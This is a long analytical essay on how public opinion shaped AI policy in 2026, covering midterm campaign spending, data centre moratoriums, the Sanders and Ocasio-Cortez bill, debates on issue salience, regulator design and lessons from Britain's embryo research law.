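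Some voters who wanted rules for AI itself could vote only on whether to allow a data centre. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, more people said they would allow a local data centre than ban it if it came with AI guardrails. Towns can't offer that bargain because they have no practical way to test a model that a company trains in one state and sells nationwide.

### The 2026 midterms

On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI companies and their critics had both spent heavily on the campaign. The main industry group, Leading the Future, takes money from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the group opposes policies that it says would stifle innovation or help China. Its main rival, Public First Action, favours safety rules and received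 $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

By 6 November, groups favouring safety or opposing the AI industry had spent $44.4 million on races, compared with $27.9 million by groups favouring innovation, according to Gage. Brad Carson, who founded the network behind Public First Action, had expected the industry to outspend his side by two to one, and told NOTUS that public support would make up for it. Because his side spent more, its successes are poor evidence that public support can make up for being outspent.

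The industry's groups had already spent $22 million by late June (Fortune, 2026), so they added only about $6 million in the last four months. Yet Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June. It may have held back because its support had become awkward for candidates. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, attacked the AI industry's campaign money and won his June race for the state Senate. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

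Both sides mostly backed winning candidates. An article on Rep. Lieu's website reports that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still awaiting a vote. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one. Groups with opposite aims can both have records like these if they back candidates who would have won anyway.

The two sides fought directly over Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Even that result is hard to interpret, because voters in a safe Democratic district had many other reasons to prefer one Democrat to another. Two groups critical of the AI industry campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost in November. But the election was a Democratic landslide, so any Republicans among them would have been at risk of losing anyway.

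Evidence on whether AI decided votes seems contradictory. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues when a September poll asked 1,502 registered voters what they cared about. The pollster was working for a new organisation launched by Bores, which had no reason to want that result.

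The two findings are compatible, because a voter can call many issues a major factor and still put AI below the rest. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been thinking of their electricity bills. An issue changes an election result only if it makes people prefer one party, and polls that autumn had conflicting results on which party voters trusted more on AI.

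Hashim concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI affected votes through other issues, such as the economy and corruption. That seems plausible, and even a small effect could have mattered. If AI moved one voter in a hundred from the Republicans to the Democrats, the gap between the parties would change by two points, enough to flip the closest seats but too little for an exit poll to detect.

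The election may change AI policy even if hardly anyone voted on AI. Voters angry about prices gave control of Congress to a party more likely to regulate AI. Politicians can also choose how to interpret the result. Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails for AI. The evidence for that is weak, but if enough members of Congress believe it, they will act as though they could lose their seats over AI.

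### Where governments went their own way

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out any licensing requirement. Several polls had already found majorities for stricter rules, and most people probably would have considered a voluntary scheme too weak.

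Federal policy then became stricter without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice. Polls had shown support for something like this, but there is no sign that officials acted because of them. By November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which left voters with little to react to.

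Britain is a simpler case, because a government with a Commons majority can usually pass the bills it wants. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published polling in late 2025 in which 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years after Labour took office, Britain still had no dedicated AI law.

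On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British bill. The conjoint experiment offers some support for that order, since British respondents preferred international rules to national ones. But they were choosing between regulations, and principles without a regulator to enforce them differ greatly from what 89% supported.

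AI's low salience probably explains much of the delay. People readily tell pollsters they want a regulator, but few British voters are likely to switch parties if they don't get one. Ministers also want investment from American technology companies and good relations with Washington. They acted faster on AI chatbots and sexualised images, where the victims were identifiable and included children.

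### Is policy systematically out of line with opinion?

Lundgren and Tallberg argue more broadly that the main approaches to AI regulation differ systematically from what citizens want. They used their seven-country experiment to predict support for all eight combinations of its three features. Predicted support was highest for international rules made by governments to promote safety, and lowest for national rules made by technology firms to promote innovation. They think the EU's AI Act is close to the most popular combination and the American approach is close to the least popular.

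The claim is strongest for American federal policy. In December 2025, Americans surveyed strongly preferred safety to innovation and favoured government over firms, while Trump's approach leaned the other way on both. The United States and Britain also had some of the highest levels of general agreement that AI requires regulation, but neither had a broad national AI law.

The evidence of a gap between policy and public opinion is weaker for China. Lundgren and Tallberg describe Chinese policy as out of step with citizens because it is national rather than international, but their Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Chinese policy differs on this point from the average preference across all seven countries, but the Chinese government has no duty to follow opinion in other countries. Chinese respondents also wanted the government in charge, as it is, and their lean towards safety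 was not statistically significant. On this evidence, Chinese policy fits Chinese opinion fairly well.

The researchers matched real policies to the eight combinations using descriptions rather than a scoring system that others could repeat. This matters because real policies rarely fit a single combination. In December 2025, for example, the US federal government favoured voluntary rules while a California law imposed safety duties. The experiment offered national and international rules but not state ones, so it can't show whether Americans consider state laws a good substitute. Even the EU has since delayed parts of the AI Act, and the comparison doesn't capture how strictly anyone enforces it.

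"Systematic" also suggests a common cause, for which the experiment provides only weak evidence. If officials resemble the highly educated professionals in the sample, whose lean towards safety was about 8.5 points weaker, that could explain some of the emphasis on innovation. But those professionals' lean towards government was stronger by a similar amount, so their views can't explain why the federal government relied on companies to regulate themselves. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that American federal policy in late 2025 was looser than most Americans wanted.

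### Blocking, direction and design

Whether the public got what it wanted has depended heavily on who else agreed with it. The public, governors and attorneys general all opposed the moratorium, and it failed. Most people wanted binding federal rules, but the White House preferred a voluntary framework and got its way. New York's ban on unreasonably risky models was probably popular too, but companies opposed it and it was dropped. The data centre votes are the only case where residents defeated large companies without needing officials to agree, because the law gave residents the final decision.

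Public opinion has therefore been most effective at blocking proposals. It has also influenced the direction of policy, but that influence is harder to measure. No state had to pass a safety law, and the three governors who signed one could be confident that few voters would object. Later versions of federal pre-emption also moved towards stricter rules, as one would expect from a government facing a worried public. But Democratic senators' votes, reported incidents or officials' own fear of the models could also explain that shift.

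The public has had very little influence on the design of the rules so far. Researchers and companies invented the published frameworks, and academics recommended the incident reports. As of December 2026, none of the three state laws included the rules that polls describe most often, such as tests that a model must pass before release. The Senate draft would come closer because it includes a power to block unsafe models, but if Congress passes it, the companies and senators involved will still have to define "unsafe".

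## Does more public attention make AI policy better or worse?

Public attention to AI increased greatly during 2026, and people who want AI regulated disagree about whether this is good. So far the public has been better at blocking AI policies than at shaping them. With more attention, voters might gain some say over what the rules contain, but they might also push legislators into passing bad ones.

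### The case for keeping some issues quiet

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* (May 2026) that once voters care about AI, politicians will use it to talk about other issues. Campaigners often assume instead that politicians will study AI and act on what the public thinks about it.

His argument starts from the premise that many of AI's effects are hard to see. If AI helps a laboratory find a drug, patients get the drug years later and credit the manufacturer. If it speeds up economic growth, nobody can tell which part of a pay rise came from AI. But a firm that replaces 200 clerks with software will be in the local news that week. The most serious dangers are hard to see too, since there may be few warning signs before someone uses AI in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. Many of AI's critics also think the technology is a scam, so they aren't looking for dangers that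 come from it working well.

People who can't trace AI's effects will tend to blame it for things that already bother them. Leicht expects that once job losses from AI become a prominent issue, voters will blame AI for unemployment of every kind. If unemployment rose from 4% to 6% because of high interest rates, demand for limits on AI would grow. An AI law would do little to satisfy that demand because it wouldn't bring the jobs back.

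Politicians have reasons to encourage the confusion. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, has campaigned against corporate power for decades and now wants to pause AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who made his name attacking large technology companies, now criticises AI developers. Leicht thinks their success will depend on whether AI remains a good way to make their main point and on how Americans feel about the economy, neither of which has much to do with how dangerous AI is.

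Leicht therefore recommends different tactics for different issues. Some issues will attract public attention whatever anyone does, and others, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, can't get anywhere without public pressure. For both kinds, he advises preparing good proposals early. For example, some politicians will probably want to tax "tokens", the units of text that AI models process. An economist could explain to them now that a higher tax on all corporate profits would be just as popular and work better.

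Leicht would keep other issues out of campaigns, including rules for the most powerful models and international treaties, because a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good. For example, a heavy-handed safety law might lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He suggests that AI companies and safety groups both spend their political money persuading politicians to talk about other subjects while the two sides negotiate.

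### The case for a hostile public

Other people who worry about powerful AI think a hostile public could make it safer, even without new laws. One reason is that hostility emboldens insiders. An engineer who finds that her company has hidden a failed safety test is more likely to tell a journalist if she expects the public to thank her. Similarly, in the early twentieth century, American reporters sold exposés of large monopolies' abuses to readers who already resented those companies. The resulting anger made it easier for President Theodore Roosevelt to break up some of the monopolies.

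Companies that fear being disliked also make public promises, which investors and regulators can later use against them. ExxonMobil published a report on its climate risks in 2018 under pressure from shareholders, after resisting for years. But companies can drop such promises. BP, which had advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum", promised in 2020 to cut its oil and gas production by 40% within ten years. It weakened the target in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025. AI companies' promises to publish safety frameworks are harder to drop in California, where the law now requires them to publish one.

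Public hostility can also slow or stop change. Public anger helped defeat the Republican attempt to repeal Barack Obama's health care law in 2017, and San Francisco and Boston have banned city officials from using facial recognition. An AI company that expects hearings, lawsuits and refused permits may spend more on safety to avoid them. The public is better at blocking changes than at starting them, so its hostility should favour caution.

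Leicht agrees that public attention is effective at blocking policies. He cites the defeat of the federal moratorium on state AI laws, in which Nashville musicians and right-wing activists only had to agree that they disliked the moratorium. They have found it much harder to agree on what Congress should do instead. This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants a particular testing regime, but not for someone who mainly wants AI to slow down.

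### Jobs and children before extinction

Campaigners who want more attention also have to decide which dangers to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend talking about everyday harms rather than human extinction. They work for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk.

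In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. But 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their children might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

In October the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (including human extinction). Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

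The test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them would get someone to sign a petition or call a legislator. The researchers' focus groups give some reason to doubt that messages about jobs would, because people cared about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also used only three messages per theme, and a single message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. The paper's summary calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

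Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws against everyday harms will also help prevent catastrophes. After a chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide, for instance, angry parents might persuade legislators to require safety tests before release and independent audits. Regulators could later extend both to catastrophic risks. The paper compares this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment".

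The researchers admit that such a campaign could also produce only parental controls, which might reduce the demand for stricter rules. The tests may also not transfer well to other risks. An inspector who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm learns nothing about whether it can help design a virus. But an agency with trained staff and the legal power to demand access to a model would be useful for both kinds of test.

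Leicht fears that a popular movement would drop the issue of extinction altogether, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result. This is a good argument for joining a coalition, but it doesn't show that the other members would fight for rules on extinction, which the public ranks among its least pressing concerns about AI.

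### AI populism

In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun defines AI populists as people who see AI as a project that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing on everyone else, and who want to resist it largely regardless of whether they find ChatGPT useful. Sun wrote the article in April, after a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre. A note at the councilman's door read "NO DATA CENTERS".

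Sun's account partly supports Leicht's. She writes that people who care a lot about AI no longer tend to know a lot about it, and that politicians cite AI to justify whatever they already wanted. Sanders can cite it as a reason to tax billionaires, and the Pentagon as a reason to control private companies.

But Sun doubts that officials and companies can press ahead while people feel this way. She wants a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears and shares the gains from AI, though she admits she doesn't know what it would contain. Her friends in the industry complain that blocking data centres only moves them abroad. She says they are probably right, but that most people have no other way to influence AI and will use whatever influence they have.

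### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would turn opposition to data centres into national AI policy. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws covering five subjects and expressly ended the freeze.

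| Subject | What the new laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| Safety | The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release |
| Work and wealth | Policies prevent job losses from AI, and the public shares the wealth it creates |
| Bills and the environment | New data centres don't raise household bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment |
| Local control | Affected communities can approve or reject a data centre |
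| Subsidies and labour | Data centres receive no public subsidies and create union jobs |

The bill would also ban exports of computer chips for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws on all these subjects, so at first the ban would probably cover most of the world, including American allies.

Leicht calls the proposal incoherent and says even its likely supporters now defend only its ability to "send a message". Nat Purser, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects in more detail in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Purser calls the list of conditions a progressive "grab bag" and thinks that tackling so many problems at once makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. The definition of an AI data centre is also too broad, because it includes any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling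 or server racks that use a lot of power. The freeze could therefore stop a company from building a data centre for online banking.

Critics also doubt the freeze would slow AI much. Existing data centres would keep running, and developers could look for ways to get more from them. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* suggests a one-year freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months. Purser points to Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 while companies kept building elsewhere in the region.

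A reader who replied to Purser on Asterisk thought the export ban would largely stop companies from moving their work to countries like Malaysia, because they couldn't send the chips there. The reader also called the bill the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was proposing. Purser agreed that the bill would slow AI somewhat if it could pass, but didn't want the United States to use its shrinking influence over chip supplies to get other countries to adopt American labour and environmental policies.

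In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors call the freeze "a reasonable pause" to ensure the safety of humanity. The freeze would also give AI companies a strong reason to help pass some kind of AI law, because they could no longer keep building while legislators argue. But that law might be weak, because Congress can always repeal the moratorium without meeting its conditions.

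Other defenders value the bill as a way to bring people together. It might introduce someone who is angry about electricity prices to the idea that AI could escape human control. But so far the allies disagree about what AI is. Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, calls a moratorium essential but says Sanders has fallen for the industry's exaggerations. Marx also accepts a description of chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids", which was badly out of date by 2026. Someone who believes that description has no reason to want the government to test models for catastrophic risks.

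Some sympathetic critics feared that the bill would turn data centres into a partisan issue. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, for example, supports a moratorium but warns that partisan language could break up the coalition behind it. This hadn't happened by August, when the Republican candidates for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania both backed pauses on new data centres, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres. The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026) describes a September conference against AI where the main speakers were Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

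However, the freeze on buildings spread, while the rules for AI did not. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's separate call for companies to stop building machines that humans can't control, and none endorsed it. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, said that a pause was fine, "but then what?" After the election, House Democrats held a press conference to urge Congress to pass the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine on energy prices, the power grid and pollution. The bill gained support through grievances that have little to do with making AI safe, much as Leicht would have predicted.

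### Which assumptions hold up?

Leicht and those who welcome public hostility both assume that politicians respond more to issues people care about. Most studies that start from polls support this, although Barabas found the opposite. But these studies mainly measure the direction of policy, so attention could still make rules less precise even if it makes politicians more responsive.

There is only a little evidence on whether public attention has made AI laws less precise. When Illinois required independent audits in July 2026, AI was more salient than when California and New York passed weaker requirements, and the Illinois law is no vaguer than theirs. But AI was still a low priority for most voters, so we can't infer from this case how legislators will write laws when many more people are paying attention.

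Leicht's plan also depends on whether quiet policymaking favours industry, as Culpepper found it did in company takeovers. Leicht answers that AI is different because supporters of regulation have money, expertise and good connections in Washington. He has a point about money, since groups favouring safety or opposing the industry outspent the industry's allies in the 2026 midterms. But New York's dropped ban on unreasonably risky models and the House's little-noticed moratorium clause suggest that supporters of regulation have had less success in getting the policies they want.

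AI companies will compromise only if they fear something worse. Suppose a negotiated testing law would cost them $2 billion and a law passed in anger would cost them $10 billion. If a deal reduced the chance of the angry law from 30% to 5%, it would save them $2.5 billion on average (0.25 × 10), and they should accept it. But many angry voters are thinking about their electricity bills, which a testing law wouldn't lower, so the deal might reduce the chance only to 20%. It would then save the companies $1 billion on average, less than the $2 billion it would cost them, and they should reject it.

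Keeping AI out of the news makes a deal even less attractive to companies. If the chance of a law passed in anger is only 15%, eliminating it saves them an expected $1.5 billion, which is still less than the deal costs. Leicht sees part of this problem and wants safety advocates to use the threat of populism to push companies into a compromise without helping populism grow. That works only while someone else makes the threat credible.

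Advocates of hostility to AI have to assume that it slows harmful uses more than beneficial ones. Whether it does depends on what people obstruct. A ban on police use of facial recognition affects little else. A shortage of data centres is much less selective, because a developer that thinks it is in a race might keep training its next model and raise prices for hospitals. American opposition to nuclear power also had mixed effects, making reactors safer but delaying them. People who expect a catastrophe from AI within a few years may accept such side effects, because they think almost any delay is worth having.

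Finally, Leicht assumes that companies and safety groups can keep an issue quiet. It is too late to do that for data centres. When the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium on them in October 2025, most people dismissed the idea, its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within six months, a bill proposing one was in Congress. People didn't need a campaign to notice a large building going up nearby or a higher electricity bill. Keeping quiet is much more practical for the details of model testing, which few voters will notice by themselves.

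### Is it democratic to keep an issue quiet?

Leicht's plan would deliberately delay the public's say on a technology that may change everyone's life. He says the delay worries him too, but argues that voters elect representatives to work on difficult problems during their term and can then judge what they did. He would give politicians a quiet period until at least the next presidential election, in 2028, and thinks the public will get its say eventually.

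This view of representation is reasonable and close to Burke's. But voters can judge a record only if they know about it, and an issue that gets little attention while legislators negotiate may well get little afterwards. Some decisions about AI may also be hard to reverse by 2028. If a weak testing law let a company release a dangerous model's weights (the files needed to run it), people would make copies that no later Congress could recall.

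It also matters how the issue avoids public attention. A committee can work on a dull technical bill in public, with hearings and published drafts, and let anyone interested follow it. That respects voters even if hardly any of them watch. Paying for campaigns to make candidates avoid the subject is harder to defend, because it takes the choice away from voters who would have cared. Leicht's reply justifies letting representatives decide, but not letting the companies they regulate help choose what they discuss.

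## How can broad public demands be turned into workable rules?

Voters can control a technical policy without following its details if the law separates the choices they have views on from the ones they don't. Elected politicians set the policy's aim and hard limits, and a specialist body chooses the tests, forms and deadlines. In American drug law, for example, Congress requires a new drug to be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which trials would show that.

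This arrangement suits opinion on AI, where the wish for caution seems fairly settled but many answers to questions about specific rules don't reflect real opinions. Brookings' *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* describes a similar pattern in three older case studies, in which most Americans thought AI should be carefully managed but disagreed about the rules for particular uses.

### When delegation serves voters

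Suppose voters want testing rules at 60 on the strictness scale used earlier. Legislators who write the tests themselves aim for 60, but they don't understand the technology and are equally likely to end up at 40 or 80. An agency of specialists hits whatever it aims for, but its staff talk mostly to companies and aim for 50. The policy ends up 20 points from what voters want if legislators write the tests, and 10 points away if the agency does. Delegation leaves voters worse off if the agency aims below 40.

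Faster technical change makes the legislators' mistakes larger and so strengthens the case for delegating, even to a somewhat biased agency. The law can also limit the bias. If it forbids any test looser than 50, an agency that would have preferred 30 is only 10 points off target.

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to share the interests of the companies it regulates. Lack of expertise makes this more likely, because the regulator has to rely on what companies tell it. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency's acting head told senators that it would need about 10,000 more staff to do all such work itself. An AI regulator would also struggle to do its own testing, because anyone able to test the most capable models could earn far more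 by building them.

A specialist body can also drift away from the aim voters had in mind. In February 2025, British ministers renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Parliament did not vote on the change because no Act had defined the institute's purpose.

Delegating decisions to a regulator respects what voters want only if the law states the regulator's aim and says which duties take priority when they conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. A regulator also needs enough money to check companies' claims independently, and board members who don't depend on the industry. If it publishes its decisions and the reasons for them, legislators can overrule it and voters can tell who is responsible.

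### How Britain regulated embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilisation of an egg outside the body, was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. The technique also let scientists study human embryos in the laboratory. *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019) quotes a description of the British public as divided between "pride in technological achievement", pleasure at the new treatment, and unease at science that seemed out of control. Many people apparently felt all of these at once, much as they now do about AI.

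The government announced a committee of inquiry in July 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Seven of its 16 members were doctors or scientists, none of whom worked on IVF. The others included solicitors, social workers and a theologian. The committee took evidence from about 300 specialists and organisations and received another 695 submissions from the public. At its second meeting one member, the biologist Anne McLaren, taught the rest how an embryo develops.

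All 16 members of Warnock's committee agreed that the law should give human embryos some protection. A majority would allow licensed research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Three members opposed any research, and four more accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, so at most nine supported all of its recommendations on research. Warnock thought the split made the committee more representative, and that the public might have suspected a unanimous committee of bias. The committee also asked how the law should treat an embryo, which people with different beliefs could discuss, rather than whether an embryo is a person.

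McLaren had biological reasons for choosing 14 days. At about that point a visible line called the primitive streak appears, the embryo can no longer split into twins, and the nervous system has not begun to form. But one medical college suggested 17 days, and two other organizations suggested the end of implantation, when the embryo has attached to the womb. Warnock later conceded that the committee could have chosen a slightly different number. Immanuel Jakobovits, the Chief Rabbi, complained that the committee had split the difference "at some random point".

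A specific number had political advantages. Warnock defended the 14-day limit on human embryo research by saying that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). In an interview quoted by BioEdge, she called the limit the only reason the law got through Parliament.

That may be too strong, because a lot happened between the 1984 report and the 1990 law. In February 1985, members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 to advance Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but the bill later ran out of time. The Medical Research Council, a public research funder, then helped set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied Warnock's rules. Scientists complied, and Matthews and Gallego Marquez cite scholars who think this helped the law pass. In April 1990, after legislators had watched the proposed system work for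 about five years, the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep a research embryo beyond 14 days. It also created an authority to license clinics and decide which research projects were necessary or desirable. Doctors and embryo researchers can't chair the authority, and they must be a minority of its members. Parliament updated the law in 2001, to cover stem cell research, and again in 2008 after a planned review.

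### Which parts would work for AI?

The most useful feature for AI is that only Parliament can change the limit, while the authority grants licences case by case. In 2024 the authority recommended extending the limit from 14 days to 28, according to Progress Educational Trust's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. It had to ask the government because it couldn't make the change itself. An AI law could likewise let a regulator choose the safety tests but require elected politicians to decide whether to allow, say, a system that nobody can shut down.

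Voluntary licensing before legislation passes is also worth copying, since it tests the rules while legislators are still debating. It is one way to have a proposal ready before an issue becomes salient. But British embryologists depended on the Medical Research Council for grants. Large AI companies don't need government grants, so a voluntary body would have much less influence over them.

The time the public had to adjust is harder to copy. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-Day Rule* reports Warnock's view that the six years between her report and the Act let the public get used to embryo research. That is much too long to wait when AI developers replace their best models within months.

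AI also lacks a number as stable as 14 days, which marks the same stage of an embryo's development now as it did in 1984. The usual substitute is the amount of computing used to train a model, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could build a model that would once have needed nine times the threshold without exceeding 10²⁶ operations. To keep covering the same abilities, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

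The 14-day limit was also easy to accept because it ruled out almost nothing that scientists could do at the time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor points out that nobody could then keep an embryo alive for more than a few days. She wonders whether the rule was ever more than a symbol. Researchers reached 13 days in 2016, and calls for a longer limit followed. This suggests that legislators should set limits on AI before companies can reach them and have a reason to lobby against them. AI companies might reach a limit within a few months, whereas embryo researchers took more than 30 years.

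In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a new legal maximum of 30 days for embryo research. Each project going beyond day 14 would have its own limit within that maximum, which the authority would enforce as a condition of the licence. A similar arrangement could work well for AI, with the legislature setting an outer limit and the regulator setting tighter limits for each model.

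Even a successful law can fail to cover a new technology. In a briefing on reform of the Act, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that scientists can now grow models of embryos from stem cells, and that the British rules don't cover these models. Treating them as embryos would bring them under the rules, but a similar legal interpretation in Australia has effectively halted this research there.

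### What people choose after hearing both sides

Warnock's committee spent two years learning about embryos before it chose a limit. Briefing people within a survey is a cheaper way to find out what they want once they are informed. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

One proposal would require any new AI program that makes important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test before release. The government or an independent tester it had approved would run the test. Survey respondents read about AI's benefits and risks, rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, and then said whether they favoured it. They went through a similar process for the other proposals.

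| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release for decision-making AI | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Government audits of decision-making AI already in use | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Companies tell the government how they trained their AI | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| Labels on realistic fake images, video and audio | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| A treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

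Most people wanted the tests even though they saw a real drawback to them. Between 59% and 69% found each argument against testing convincing, and between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing. At least 53% (84 + 69 − 100) must have found both the most popular argument for testing, that companies cut corners to beat their competitors, and the most popular one against it, that officials could build their own biases into the tests, convincing.

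Some of the support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the testing proposal 6 or higher. So at least 9% of the sample favoured the proposal but rated it no better than "just tolerable".

The survey can't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind, because nobody answered the policy questions before reading it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 81% support for the tests in March 2024, almost the same as in 2025. The 2024 survey covered 3,610 registered voters rather than all adults, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of support collapsing.

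A critic could fairly object that the briefing compared the tests to drug trials, which most people like, before giving any arguments. One argument in favour also described workers whom an AI program had wrongly accused of benefit fraud, while no argument against described anyone hurt by excessive regulation. The programme replies that experts from each side reviewed the text and that it presents the strongest arguments each side makes. A good check would be to let opponents of regulation write the briefing for a random half of the sample.

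### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, takes more time. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes, organisers survey a random sample, give people balanced reading, bring them together in small groups and let them question competing experts. The organisers then repeat the survey. Average opinions often change substantially, and on complex policies the two political sides can move closer together.

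Taiwan is the best example of a government acting soon after a deliberation on AI. *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes an online event on 23 March 2024, when fake celebrity endorsements were a common form of fraud. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages, got 1,760 usable replies and brought together 447 people in 44 groups.

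A Japanese wiki page, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, gives the ministry's figures from before and after the discussion. Afterwards, 85.5% supported large fines for platforms that misuse AI, down 4.4 points, and 85.3% said platforms should bear the main responsibility for dealing with AI's risks, down 3.2 points. Support fell only slightly, but it moved away from the stricter duties for platforms that the government was about to propose. This is some evidence that the organisers hadn't simply led people to the answer officials wanted.

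The cabinet proposed anti-fraud bills in May, and the legislature passed them by July (Taipei Times, 2024). Legislators left ministries to write the detailed rules. The law fines platforms that don't remove fake endorsements, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says the assembly's ideas became law and that scams using faked images or video then fell by more than 94% in 2025 (citing official sources). But the Taipei Times describes wide public anger about fraud, so the government would probably have acted in some form without the assembly.

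Other deliberations on AI have had less obvious effects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, concerned Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Colorado replaced the law the next year, after negotiations in a separate working group.

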